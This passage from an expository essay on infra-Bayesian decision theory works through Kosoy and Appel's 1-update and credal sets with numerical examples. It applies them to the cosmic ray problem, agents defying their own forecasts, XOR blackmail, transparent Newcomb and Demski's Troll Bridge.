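| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent considers going right, the distribution under which it certainly goes left has a value of 1, so the agent evaluates that action using the other distribution. Ordinary conditioning would divide zero by zero here.

The agent goes left. Its scores of 0.4 and 0 match EDT's, but here they are correct. This set describes a world in which the agent is free to choose and going right causes the cosmic rays, so nobody in it should go right. The EDT agent had no reason to think it lived in such a world. It believed only that if it went right, which it didn't expect to do, a ray would probably be the cause.

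The scores match because the set contains one distribution for each action, and each distribution assigns probability 1 to its action. The 1-update then selects the distribution for the action being considered and computes its expected utility. An EDT agent would do the same if someone specified the right conditional expectations by hand. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the theory, noticed this in Newcomb's problem and asked what infra-Bayesianism was doing differently. The reply was that the two theories agree there but differ in counterfactual mugging.

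Kosoy described that problem in an interview with Filan (2021) on AXRP. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you a million dollars, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, someone who would pay expects to gain $500,000 − $50 = $499,950. Once the coin has landed heads, an EDT agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because when it updates on the coin it keeps track of what its policy would have earned after tails. In the cosmic ray problem, the agent updates only on its own action, so any difference from EDT has to come from the set of distributions and the 1-update.

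### A free choice and a rare ray

Soares and Fallenstein meant the story to be about an agent whose hardware very occasionally fails, whatever the agent has decided to do. Kosoy and Appel express this with another pair of distributions. In one, the agent decides to go left, and a ray sends it right with probability 0.001. In the other, it decides to go right, and a ray sends it left with the same probability.

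| Path | Agent decides on left | Agent decides on right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 | 0.4006 |
| Right | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 | 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 | 0.5005 |

The agent goes right, this time because going right on purpose is worth 0.5. If it were worth only 0.3, the worst case for going right would be 0.3007, and the agent would go left, as it should.

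Both of these distributions appeared earlier. The one in which the agent decides on left misled the EDT agent, and on its own it made the infra-Bayesian agent go right for a bad reason. The one in which the agent decides on right, on its own, made the infra-Bayesian agent go left. Together, they give sensible scores. The agent still holds the belief that caused the trouble, unchanged, but it is no longer the agent's only belief.

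The agent needs the 1-update as well as the set of distributions. If it conditioned each distribution in the ordinary way, going right would be worth 0 under the first, where only a ray leads right, and 0.5 under the second. Going left would be worth 0.4 under the first and 0 under the second. Both paths would have a worst case of 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The 1-update breaks this tie because it lets the agent ignore a distribution's strange predictions about an action to which that distribution assigns very low probability.

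The scores are slightly too high. An agent that decides to go right gets 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995 on average, because one time in a thousand a ray sends it left and it gets 0. The 1-update gives 0.5005, because it excludes the case where the agent ends up on the left path and so counts that case as 1. Going left gets the same extra 0.001, so the comparison between the paths is still correct.

This could go wrong if rays were common and affected one decision more than the other. Suppose a ray never strikes an agent that has decided to go left but flips 30% of decisions to go right. Deciding to go right then yields 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average, so the agent should go left for 0.4. But the 1-update scores going right at 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, so the agent decides to go right. The agent can avoid this by updating on what it decides instead of on which path it takes. Deciding to go right then scores 0.35,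 so the agent goes left.

### Why one distribution that expects the action is enough

After a 1-update on an action, the worst case is the distribution with the largest p(1 − u), where p is the probability of the action and u is the expected utility given the action. For going right, this product is 0.001 × (1 − 0) = 0.001 in the distribution where the agent decides to go left, and 0.999 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4995 in the distribution where it decides to go right. The second product is about 500 times as large, so the agent evaluates going right by what happens when it goes right on purpose.

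The agent therefore diagonalizes only when every distribution in its set makes the action improbable. If even one distribution gives the action a high probability, the agent takes into account the consequences that distribution predicts. Whether the agent diagonalizes thus depends on the action's upper probability, the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. For going right, this was 0.001 when the agent had a single distribution and 0.999 when it had a free choice. The set with a free choice expresses complete uncertainty over what the agent decides, but not quite over its action, since neither distribution gives probability 1 to the agent ending up on a particular path.

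Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent should represent a decision problem with at least one distribution for each action, describing what would happen if it took that action, rather than with a single distribution for the whole problem. The agent should not try to estimate how likely it is to take each action. This gives the range of act probabilities a use that no single number has, which is what was needed to answer Spohn's complaint.

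It also differs from the uncertainty within a single distribution that Soares and Fallenstein had considered and found unsatisfactory as a repair for EDT. With a set of distributions, the agent can describe going right on purpose in a separate distribution, where the cosmic ray can't account for most of the probability of going right.

The same method works for the two bills. If we divide dollars by 20 to fit the scale from 0 to 1, the five is worth 0.25 and the ten is worth 0.5. With one distribution for each bill, in which the agent certainly takes that bill and gets its face value, the 1-update gives exactly these scores, so the agent takes the ten. If we add the earlier absurd belief, in which the agent takes the ten with probability 0.001 and gets nothing for it, the ten has a value of 0.999 under that distribution. This isn't the worst case, so the ten still scores 0.5. But if we add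 a distribution in which the agent certainly takes the ten and gets nothing, the ten scores 0 and the agent takes the five. The method protects an agent from strange beliefs about actions it hardly expects to take, but not from strange beliefs about what happens when it is certain to take them.

Kosoy and Appel also give a reason why an agent should be so uncertain about itself. We can think of the agent as having one part that makes forecasts and another that makes decisions. The deciding part can read the forecast without computing it, then do more computing of its own. With the 1-update, it also tends to prove a confident forecast wrong. It is therefore like an opponent with more computing power than the forecasting part. Infra-Bayesians already use Knightian uncertainty for such opponents, so they can use it here too.

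This is a good argument for an agent that diagonalizes, but it has less force for one that uses EDT, whose forecast that it would go left was accurate. It also has the awkward consequence that the agent with a free choice must keep a distribution it can work out is wrong in order to go on choosing the better path. Anyone who does the calculation for this agent, including the agent itself, can tell that it will decide to go right. But if it then discards the distribution in which it decides to go left, left scores 0.999 and right scores 0.5005 under the remaining one, so the agent would go left.

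## Actions never to take and actions always to take: how much uncertainty is enough

An agent that tends to defy its own forecasts is most dangerous where it has good reason to be confident in them. Kosoy and Appel worried that an agent might launch nuclear weapons because it was sure that it wouldn't. They answered that the agent should hold many distributions over its action, but they gave no numbers for this case. The calculations below use only their published definitions, but are not theirs.

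If every distribution in the agent's set gives an action the same expected utility u, the worst case after the 1-update is the distribution that makes the action most probable. The earlier formula for a single distribution then applies to the whole set, with p as the action's upper probability:

value = 1 − p(1 − u)

The formula is easier to read in terms of losses. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later restatement of the theory, scores outcomes by how bad they are, which on this scale is 1 − u. It treats missing probability as the probability of a contradiction, which adds no loss. The loss from an action is then p(1 − u), and the agent picks the action with the smallest loss. That loss can be small because the action does little harm or because the agent hardly expects to take it, and only the first is a good reason to take it.

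### An agent with one forecast

Let launching be worth 0 and refraining 0.9, and suppose the agent has a single distribution, which gives launching probability q. Then

value(launch) = 1 − q

value(refrain) = 1 − (1 − q) × 0.1 = 0.9 + 0.1q

If the agent gives launching a probability q of 0.01, launching scores 0.99 and refraining scores 0.901, so it launches. If q is 0.5, the scores are 0.5 and 0.95, so it refrains. The scores are equal when q is 1/11, or about 9%. Below that the agent always launches, and above it the agent never does, so its forecast can match its behaviour only at 1/11. There it is indifferent, and it can match the forecast by letting a random device launch one time in eleven. This seems worse than forced exploration, which made an agent try disastrous actions at some small fixed rate.

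Making the launch seem worse doesn't help, because its utility is already at the bottom of the scale. Making the alternative better does. With two actions, the scores are equal when the probability of the worse one is

(1 − u of the better action) / (sum of 1 − u for both actions)

If refraining is worth 0.99 instead of 0.9, this falls from 1/11 to 1/101. It reaches zero only if refraining is worth exactly 1, the best conceivable outcome, which few real choices offer.

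The same problem arises with an action the agent should always take. Suppose a controller at a chemical plant has to close a safety valve whenever it detects a leak. Closing the valve is worth 0.95 and leaving it open is worth 0.2. A controller that is 99% sure it will close the valve scores closing at 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.9505 and leaving it open at 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.992. It therefore leaves the valve open because it is too confident that it will close it. It would close the valve if it put its chance of failing to do so above 1/17.

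### How wide the set has to be

If the first agent has complete uncertainty over its action, its beliefs include one distribution in which it certainly launches and one in which it certainly refrains. Both upper probabilities are then 1, so the formula reduces to value = u. Launching scores 0 and refraining scores 0.9, so the agent never launches. For the controller, closing the valve scores 0.95 and leaving it open scores 0.2, so it always closes the valve.

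This choice doesn't require complete uncertainty. If refraining has upper probability 1, it scores 0.9, and launching scores less whenever its upper probability is above 0.1. An agent whose probability of launching ranges from 0 to 0.2 would therefore refrain. But how much uncertainty is enough depends on the utilities. If refraining were worth only 0.5, the upper probability of launching would have to exceed 0.5. When two actions are nearly equal in value, their upper probabilities must be nearly equal too, or the agent may take the worse one because it considered that one less likely.

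Equal upper probabilities give the right ranking whatever the utilities are, as long as the probabilities are above zero; they don't have to be 1. A single distribution can supply them by giving each action probability one half, in which case launching scores 0.5 and refraining scores 0.95. This raises the question of why the agent needs a set of distributions.

This even forecast is false, and the agent's own actions show it. Suppose the agent faces the choice every day and always refrains. A hypothesis that gives refraining a probability of one half each day loses half its weight each day, relative to a hypothesis on which the agent certainly refrains. After ten days its relative weight has fallen by a factor of 1,024, and the agent is moving back toward the confident forecast that makes it launch. A set that includes every possible sequence of launches and refusals doesn't lose weight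 this way, because one of its members gave probability 1 to exactly what happened. The set therefore fits the record as well as the confident hypothesis does. The upper probabilities of all the actions can be 1 at once because, unlike the probabilities in a single distribution, they don't have to add up to 1.

This matters more when the agent chooses among whole policies, because there are so many. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 policies, so a single distribution gives them an average probability of just under one in a thousand. Nearly all their scores are then close to 1. A policy worth 0.9 with probability 0.002 scores 0.9998, while a worthless policy with probability 0.0001 scores 0.9999, so the agent prefers the worthless one. Kosoy and Appel conclude that for every policy, the set needs some distribution that makes that policy likely.

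### Mixtures and gloomy distributions

Adding more moderate distributions to the two already in the set doesn't change the worst cases. Suppose a distribution gives launching probability w and refraining probability 1 − w, with the same utilities as before. Launching is then worth 1 − w, which is never below 0, and refraining is worth 0.9 + 0.1w, which is never below 0.9. The agent therefore still refrains when the set includes the forecast of a 1% chance of launching, even though that forecast on its own made it launch.

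As with any credal set, a weighted average is never worse than the worst of the elements averaged, and this remains true after the 1-update. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the same fact to implement an infra-Bayesian agent as a computer program. The program stores only the corners of the agent's set. Updating turns straight lines into straight lines, so the program never has to add a corner.

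Adding a distribution with different consequences can lower an action's score if those consequences are bad enough, even if the distribution makes the action less likely. In Kosoy and Appel's example, an action is certain and has value 0.8 under one distribution, but has probability 0.3 and value 0.1 under another. The second distribution sets the score, at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. But a distribution that gives an action probability p can't lower the action's score below 1 − p, however bad the consequences it predicts.

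### Predictable from the outside

An engineer who knows the agent's set and utilities can calculate the scores of 0 and 0.9 and be certain that the agent won't launch, even though the set includes a distribution in which it certainly launches. This is consistent because the engineer is predicting what the agent will do, while the agent uses its set to compare actions. A wide set doesn't make the agent erratic, just as working out the consequences of a bad move doesn't make a chess player erratic.

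The engineer should be careful about telling the agent, though. Suppose that before the agent acts, it hears a forecaster announce what it will do. The agent's set contains two distributions. In one, the forecaster announces a launch and the agent launches. In the other, the forecaster announces that the agent will refrain and the agent refrains. The agent has complete uncertainty over its action, since each action is certain under one of the distributions.

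But the agent can now choose a policy, such as doing the opposite of whatever the forecaster announces. That policy conflicts with both distributions, so the 1-update gives it the value 1. The policy of always refraining conflicts only with the first distribution and gets the value 0.9. The agent therefore prefers to do the opposite, and it launches when the forecaster announces that it will refrain.

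The designer can fix this by including distributions in which the forecaster is wrong. In one of these, the forecaster announces that the agent will refrain, but the agent launches and gets 0, so defiance now scores 0. Always refraining still scores 0.9, because it conflicts with the new distribution and so has value 1 there. An agent that hears a forecast before acting needs complete uncertainty over its policy, including how it would respond to the forecast. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* makes this assumption, starting each problem with "complete ambiguity over the policy". The designer therefore can't leave out the defiant policy on the grounds that the forecaster never makes mistakes.

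### Where the ceiling is set

The 1-update values excluded outcomes at 1 because 1 is the top of the scale, but a designer has some freedom over where the top is. Squeezing all the ordinary utilities into the lower half of the scale has the same effect as leaving them alone and valuing excluded outcomes at 2. If M is the ceiling, the formula becomes

value = M − p(M − u)

When p is 1, M cancels and the value is u. The ranking of launching and refraining is then the same for any ceiling at least as high as the utilities. A ceiling of 0 would make the excluded outcomes the worst case and ruin the comparison. More generally, M doesn't affect the ranking whenever all the actions have the same upper probability.

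When the upper probabilities are unequal, the ceiling can determine which action the agent chooses. The table shows this for two agents, one with a single forecast and one that assigns an upper probability of 1 to refraining and less than 1 to launching.

| Ceiling | Single forecast: launches if its probability of launching is below | Set: refrains only if the upper probability of launching is above |
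|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.4998 | 0.9991 |

As the ceiling rises, the agent with a single forecast takes whichever action it thinks less likely, while the agent with a set needs its uncertainty to be closer and closer to complete. At a ceiling of 1,000, an upper probability of 0.999 for launching isn't enough, because launching scores 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is higher than 0.9.

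The thresholds in the last column also apply to an agent with a prior over several hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight w to the hypothesis that it certainly won't launch and the remaining weight to complete uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel describe the first hypothesis as a claim that the agent has no free will in the situation. This hypothesis adds wM to the score for launching, so with a ceiling of 1 the agent launches only if w is above 0.9, while with a ceiling of 1,000 a weight of one in a thousand is enough. Kosoy and Appel note that the agent at least discredits such a hypothesis by defying it, but that doesn't make up for taking a harmful action.

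A designer might still want a high ceiling because it lets the agent handle more problems with predictors, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. Kosoy and Appel treat this as a trade-off, since a higher ceiling also leads to more diagonalization. This drawback disappears for an agent with complete uncertainty over its policy, but if the uncertainty is only nearly complete, the diagonalization can result in a launch.

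### Whether to rescale

The 1-update does not scale the remaining probability back up. This omission alone might produce the result, making the set of distributions unnecessary. One can test this by having the agent normalize its belief after updating on each action.

For a single distribution, E(0) is 1 − p and E(1) is 1, so the score becomes

(pu + (1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p = u

Rescaling gives the expected utility conditional on the action, as in EDT. Aryal and colleagues treat the agreement with Bayes' rule in such cases as a check that their program works. Launching now scores 0 and refraining 0.9, so the agent no longer prefers to launch. But rescaling also brings back the cosmic ray problem and, for an agent that is certain it won't launch, the division by zero.

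An agent with a single distribution therefore defies its forecasts because the rescaling is omitted, but the sets work even with rescaling. In the set where going right summons the ray, each path has upper probability 1, so rescaling subtracts 0 and divides by 1. The scores stay at 0.4 and 0, and the agent goes left. In the set with a free choice and a rare ray, rescaling subtracts 0.001 from each score and divides by 0.999. The scores of 0.4006 and 0.5005 become 0.4 and 0.5, and the agent still goes right.

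For each action, the agent here updates the whole set of distributions and then rescales them all by the same factor. This preserves the difference between the distribution that gave going right a high probability and the one that gave it a very low probability. Ordinary conditioning rescales each distribution separately, which is why the agent with a free choice could not tell the two paths apart.

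If all of an agent's distributions make some action unlikely, rescaling them can trap the agent in a self-fulfilling prophecy, but without rescaling it may take the action precisely because they make it unlikely. An agent with complete uncertainty over its action doesn't have to choose between these methods, because both give the same scores.

### Infinite utility and the choice of what to update on

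In the version of the theory where excluded outcomes are worth infinity, nearly complete uncertainty no longer helps, because the agent discards every distribution that doesn't give the action probability 1. Given the two distributions, one in which it certainly launches and one in which it certainly refrains, it still scores launching at 0 and refraining at 0.9. Given the set where going right summons the ray, it still goes left.

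However, the free choice with a rare ray breaks down. Neither distribution gives either path probability 1, because a ray might always intervene. The agent discards both distributions whether it updates on going left or on going right. Both paths then score infinity, so a one-in-a-thousand risk is enough to make the agent lose everything it knew about where they lead.

As when rays were common, the agent can avoid this by updating on its decision instead of its path. One distribution is certain that the agent decides to go left, and the other is certain that it decides to go right. Updating on either decision keeps the distribution that is certain of it, including the risk of a ray. Deciding to go left scores 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.3996 and deciding to go right scores 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995, so the agent decides to go right. These scores are its true expected utilities, without the extra 0.001 that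 the 1-update added.

Schwarz gives independent reasons for describing an agent's options this way. In one example, a robot sends its motors a command to move left. The floor may be slippery or a glass wall may be in the way, so the robot thinks it has only a 0.8 chance of moving. Because the robot can't simply choose to move left, Schwarz suggests treating the command as the option. The robot can then learn from experience how often each command has the intended effect. In the infinite version of the theory, updating on moving left would discard the distribution in which the robot sends the command, but updating on the command would keep it.

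But the infinite version works only if the agent is certain of its decision, and Schwarz doubts that anyone is entitled to such certainty about an ordinary fact, even one about their own mind. You could be wrong about what you have decided, or about whether you have decided anything. If each distribution allows a one-in-a-billion chance of such a mistake, both decisions score infinity again. Schwarz's solution is to represent each possible command by a special element in the agent's probability function. This element doesn't describe anything in the world, so the agent can become certain of it when choosing, with no fact to be wrong about. He sets aside cases in which something interferes before the decision is made, such as a demon that detects that the agent is about to decide to turn left and makes it decide to turn right instead.

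If scores are capped at 1, a one-in-a-billion doubt about what the agent has decided can change the score of either decision by at most a billionth, so the agent doesn't need anything more delicate.

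## Where the set of distributions comes from, and the objections to it

In every example so far, someone wrote the agent's set of distributions by hand. For the cosmic ray problem, Kosoy and Appel tried one set in which going right causes the ray and another in which rays are rare, and the agent made a sensible choice with each. But an agent also needs a way to derive its set from what it knows. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 work gives one, as part of a more general study of what a hypothesis about the world should look like.

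### Hypotheses with and without a place for the agent's choice

A first-person hypothesis takes a policy as input and gives a belief about what will happen if the agent follows it. A third-person hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent, and doesn't take a policy as input, so the agent can use it only by updating on a fact about itself, such as "my policy is π". Causal decision theorists tend to think in terms of first-person hypotheses, and evidential decision theorists in terms of third-person ones.

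To turn a first-person hypothesis into a third-person one, the agent takes the belief that goes with each policy, labels every history in it with that policy, and forms the union of all these beliefs. If E_π(f) is the expectation of f when the agent follows π, the new belief gives f the expectation

E(f) = min over all policies π of E_π(f)

This is total uncertainty over the agent's own policy, which Kosoy and Appel describe as free will. To go back, the agent does a 1-update on "my policy is π". This in effect leaves only the belief that goes with π, and the agent then reads off the history.

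In the example with the two bills, the union is the set used earlier, which contains, for each action, one distribution that assigns it probability 1. Updating on each action gives back the original values of 0.25 and 0.5.

The round trip can fail when it starts from a third-person belief. Suppose an agent has a single distribution, on which it takes the five with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes the ten and gets nothing. Updating gives 0.999 × 0.25 + 0.001 = 0.25075 for the five and 0.999 for the ten. If the agent then forms the union, it gets two a-measures, one with weight 0.999 on the five and a guaranteed utility of 0.001, and the other with weight 0.001 on the worthless ten and a guaranteed utility of 0.999. This differs from the original belief. For example, a utility of 0 everywhere now has an expectation of 0.001 instead of 0.

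Kosoy and Appel prove that the translations between first-person and third-person beliefs are consistent with each other for exactly those third-person beliefs that stay the same when translated into first-person form and back. Such a belief combines a system of counterfactuals, one for each policy, with no opinion about which policy the agent will follow. An agent can still forecast its own behaviour, but the first-person hypothesis it extracts will mix the consequences of each policy with a reward for deviating from the forecast.

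(They also consider hypotheses that describe the world one step at a time instead of all at once. The translations there work in much the same way, with total uncertainty over the next action in place of total uncertainty over the policy.)

### What a policy can influence

Labelling each history with a policy lets the world depend on the policy in any way, including on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Kosoy and Appel call hypotheses of this general kind acausal. They get two narrower classes by changing what a state of the world records.

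In a pseudocausal hypothesis, the state is only a history, called a destiny. The agent updates on the destiny being one that its policy could have produced. If it acts against the destiny, the resulting contradiction has the highest utility. The policy therefore matters only because it makes some destinies impossible, and the agent should choose a policy that rules out the bad ones.

In a causal hypothesis, the state is a complete rule for how the environment responds to whatever the agent does. Every action has an ordinary result, and the agent influences the world only through the actions it takes. All standard Bayesian environments are causal in this sense.

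The table shows which problems with predictors each class can express.

| Class | A state records | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | How the environment responds to actions | Only with Nirvana as an added state | Only with Nirvana as an added state | No |
| Pseudocausal | The history | Yes | Yes | Not without added noise |
| Acausal | The policy and the history | Yes | Yes | Yes |

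In counterfactual mugging, the agent's payoff after tails depends on what it would have done after heads. A causal hypothesis can't express this dependence, because an ordinary environment responds only to actions the agent takes. A pseudocausal hypothesis can, because the coin lands heads half the time, and the agent then has a chance to disprove a false prediction.

XOR blackmail is a more detailed example of this. A homeowner has a 10% chance of termites. A blackmailer who knows whether she has them and can predict her response sends her a letter demanding money if either she has termites or she would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. So if she would pay, she gets the letter only when the house has no termites, and if she would refuse, she gets it only when it does. Once the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying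 can't get rid of termites, and an agent with a policy of paying loses money whenever the house has none.

Suppose a sound house has utility 0.9, termites reduce this by 0.5, and paying reduces it by 0.1. The homeowner doesn't know what the blackmailer predicts, and any history in which she proves the prediction wrong has utility 1.

| Policy | Blackmailer predicts payment | Blackmailer predicts refusal | Worst case |
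|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Refuse | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94 | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85 | 0.85 |

She refuses. The worst case for both policies is that the blackmailer predicts correctly, so allowing for false predictions doesn't change her scores.

With other utilities it could have changed them, but Kosoy and Appel give a condition under which it never does. Suppose a predictor expects one policy and the agent follows another. Let e be the probability that the agent exposes the mistake. Let d be the distance between the distribution over histories that goes with the prediction and the nearest distribution that a correct prediction would have allowed. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If e is at least xd for every such pair of policies, false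 predictions make no difference to an agent whose ordinary utilities lie between 0 and x.

When the blackmailer wrongly predicts refusal, the homeowner exposes the error only if she has termites, so e is 0.1. The two distributions have no history in common, so d is 1. The condition therefore holds for x = 0.1, which covers only utilities up to a tenth of the maximum. The homeowner's utilities are higher, and her scores are right only because being mistaken for someone who refuses happens to do her no harm.

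In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that wrongly finds the box empty never gets to show what it would have done with a full one. So e is 0, and no positive x works. An acausal hypothesis handles this case because it labels every history with a policy. The histories in which the box is empty belong to a different policy, so the agent excludes them when it updates on its own policy.

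Kosoy leans towards the view that an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent needn't succeed here, and her reason concerns learning. A problem that isn't pseudocausal can require the agent to follow its policy even after it sees something impossible under its hypothesis, when a learning agent ought to discard that hypothesis. When a reader replied that he expected learning agents to solve such problems anyway, she said there was probably an impossibility theorem to be found.

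### The agent as its own adversary

The recipe makes the agent completely uncertain about its policy, but it doesn't show that this uncertainty is reasonable. Kosoy and Appel justify it by comparing an agent that can read its own forecast and defy it to an adversary with more computing power than the agent's forecasting part.

The agent with a single forecast about launching nuclear weapons is an example, since it proved every forecast wrong except a forecast of 1/11. The agent can't refute a set of distributions that contains every possibility.

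However, an agent with this set refrains every time, so the uncertainty removes the behaviour that justified it. The argument can still work, because it depends on what the agent would do with a narrower forecast. Similarly, a sound agent needs to have the chicken rule even though it never acts on the rule.

The argument therefore depends on the 1-update, because the 1-update would lead the agent to defy the narrower forecast. To persuade someone who designs EDT agents, Kosoy and Appel need their separate argument for the 1-update, in which excluded outcomes are contradictions.

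### What the recipe takes for granted

One objection is that the infra-Bayesian recipe starts from a first-person hypothesis, which already specifies what each policy leads to. This objection is serious because the agent choosing between the two bills didn't have that information. The proof-based agents had the source code of their world and had to work out from it what would follow if they took the ten.

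One critic made a related complaint about Newcomb's problem. The modeller includes the cases in which the predictor is wrong, then gives them the highest utility so that the worst-case rule ignores them. The critic argued that she could have excluded these cases at the start, and that the extra step makes her own assumption look like a result of the theory.

Kosoy answered that the critic was comparing the wrong things. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in the form the theory needs. She thinks agents should be judged by how well they do when they have to learn this. A standard reinforcement learner that repeatedly plays an arbitrary Newcomb-type game may never reach the best possible reward, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably will if the game is pseudocausal. The designer of such a learner only has to supply a prior that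 includes the right hypothesis, rather than the hypothesis itself.

Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills gives probability w to the hypothesis that the ten is worth 0.5 and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that it is worth nothing. Both hypotheses value the five at 0.25 and include complete uncertainty over the action. In a single round, the ten scores 0.5w, so the agent takes the five whenever w is below one half. Both hypotheses predict the result of taking the five equally well, so the agent doesn't learn which one is true.

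If there are T rounds, the agent can try the ten once and take whichever bill turns out to be better from then on. If the ten is good, it gets 0.5T in total, and if not, it gets 0.25(T − 1). Taking the five throughout gives 0.25T. Trying the ten is therefore better if

w × 0.5T + (1 − w) × 0.25(T − 1) > 0.25T

which simplifies to w > 1/(T + 1). With 99 rounds, the agent tries the ten as long as it gives the good hypothesis a probability above 1%.

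This calculation doesn't use the agent's probability of taking the ten, so believing that an action is unlikely can no longer make it look bad. This is an improvement over the agents that got stuck. But the agent may still never test an action it believes is bad, like the person who avoids a restaurant. It then has the usual reasons to experiment and faces the usual risk of traps.

### Ignorant of the act but not of its cause

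Another objection is that the choice of set determines the answer. Suppose the cosmic ray problem has its original values, and the agent's set contains one distribution that assigns probability 1 to going left on purpose and another that assigns probability 1 to going right on purpose. Now add a third that assigns probability 1 to going right because of a ray.

| Path | Certain of left on purpose | Certain of right on purpose | Certain of right because of a ray |
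|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the first two distributions, left scores 0.4 and right scores 0.5, so the agent goes right. With all three, right scores 0, so the agent goes left. The agent was already completely uncertain about its action with the first two, so adding the third only makes it uncertain about why it would go right.

If we also add a distribution that is certain of going left because of a ray, left scores 0 as well, and the agent has no preference. To solve the problem, the agent therefore has to be ignorant of its action but not of what causes that action.

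The added distribution doesn't have to be certain that a ray makes the agent go right. Suppose it gives probability p to going right because of a ray and the rest to going left on purpose. After the 1-update, right has the value 1 − p. If p is above 0.6, this value is below 0.4 and the agent goes left.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the problem can be encoded in more than one way, but they think each encoding gives a sensible answer for the world it describes. In a world where going right might always be caused by a ray, and nothing limits how likely this is, a cautious agent should go left. Their recipe adds the third distribution only if the first-person hypothesis allows that choosing to go right might cause a ray. This is a fair reply, but the cosmic ray problem was about what a sensible agent should infer about the cause of its action, and the recipe requires the designer to settle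 that in advance through the first-person hypothesis.

The doubt is better represented in the prior. Suppose the agent gives probability ε to a hypothesis on which going right always summons a ray and 1 − ε to one on which it never does. Each hypothesis is a set with one distribution for each path. Going right then scores 0.5(1 − ε), and going left still scores 0.4, so the agent goes right if ε is below 0.2. A far-fetched worry in the prior counts only in proportion to its probability, whereas it would count in full as one of the distributions in a set.

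The definitions let the designer put the worry in either the prior or the set. While defending worst-case reasoning in general, Kosoy has suggested a principle for choosing between them. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it can't know, not about what it merely doesn't know yet. An agent can learn how often cosmic rays strike, so on this principle the ray belongs in the prior. The agent's own action belongs in the set, because the agent might defy anything it learned about that action. The line will be harder to draw in other cases, a difficulty much like deciding how wide an interval to use for the urn with an unknown mixture of balls.

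### Do counterfactuals have to match conditionals?

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* approaches the subject from EDT. He describes two ways to think about what would happen if an agent acted differently. On one view, the agent's counterfactual expectations are beliefs in their own right, and only a few coherence rules constrain them, just as the axioms of probability allow many priors. On the other, supposing an action means adding it to what the agent knows and seeing what follows.

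Demski rejects the permissive form of the first view because it lets counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, which exposes the agent to the Dutch book mentioned earlier. He also thinks the second view is probably wrong because of the Troll Bridge problem.

An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates an action by updating on it, which sounds like the second view. Kosoy told Demski that the 2021 work shows how to read infra-Bayesian hypotheses as joint beliefs about observations and actions, in the style of EDT. But an agent with a set of distributions may have no single conditional expectation that a bookmaker could use for comparison. In the case of the free choice and the rare ray, for example, the two distributions gave different expectations for going right.

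Demski compared such beliefs to a market in which the buying price differs from the selling price, and suspected that a broader theory could cover both. Nobody has worked out his betting argument for agents of this kind. Kosoy questioned whether such arguments matter, because if nobody in the agent's environment offers the bets, it isn't clear why the agent should mind being open to them. Demski agreed that this is a weakness, but pointed out that betting arguments have often led to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

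### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem whose main results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and staying put has a utility of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.

In the probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability 1 to anything it can prove. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross immediately if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise, it crosses only if crossing has the higher expected utility. The troll counts the chicken rule as a dumb reason to cross.

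1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
2. Because of the proof, I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so I can't have crossed for the sake of expected utility.
3. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

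The agent doesn't cross. It would refuse even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it has proved that the bridge will explode if it crosses and so sees no chance of getting the 10. A logical inductor that faces the bridge repeatedly may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

The chicken rule was meant to protect agents from spurious proofs, but here it makes a new one possible. Forced exploration doesn't help, because the troll can treat a random crossing as dumb too. Demski sees this as a dilemma, because agents that give up the rule are open to the older and much more common spurious proofs.

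Some readers thought the agent was sensible. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it might be right to avoid a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. Demski agreed this was arguable for an agent that needs proofs, but not for one that can weigh probabilities.

He illustrated the mistake with a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves if she puts her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she would bungle it too. She therefore doesn't make the move. In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of more mistakes to come. The reasoning is circular only if those later mistakes are the whole reason the move looks foolish. An agent that fears going right because only a damaged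 agent would go right reasons in a similar circle.

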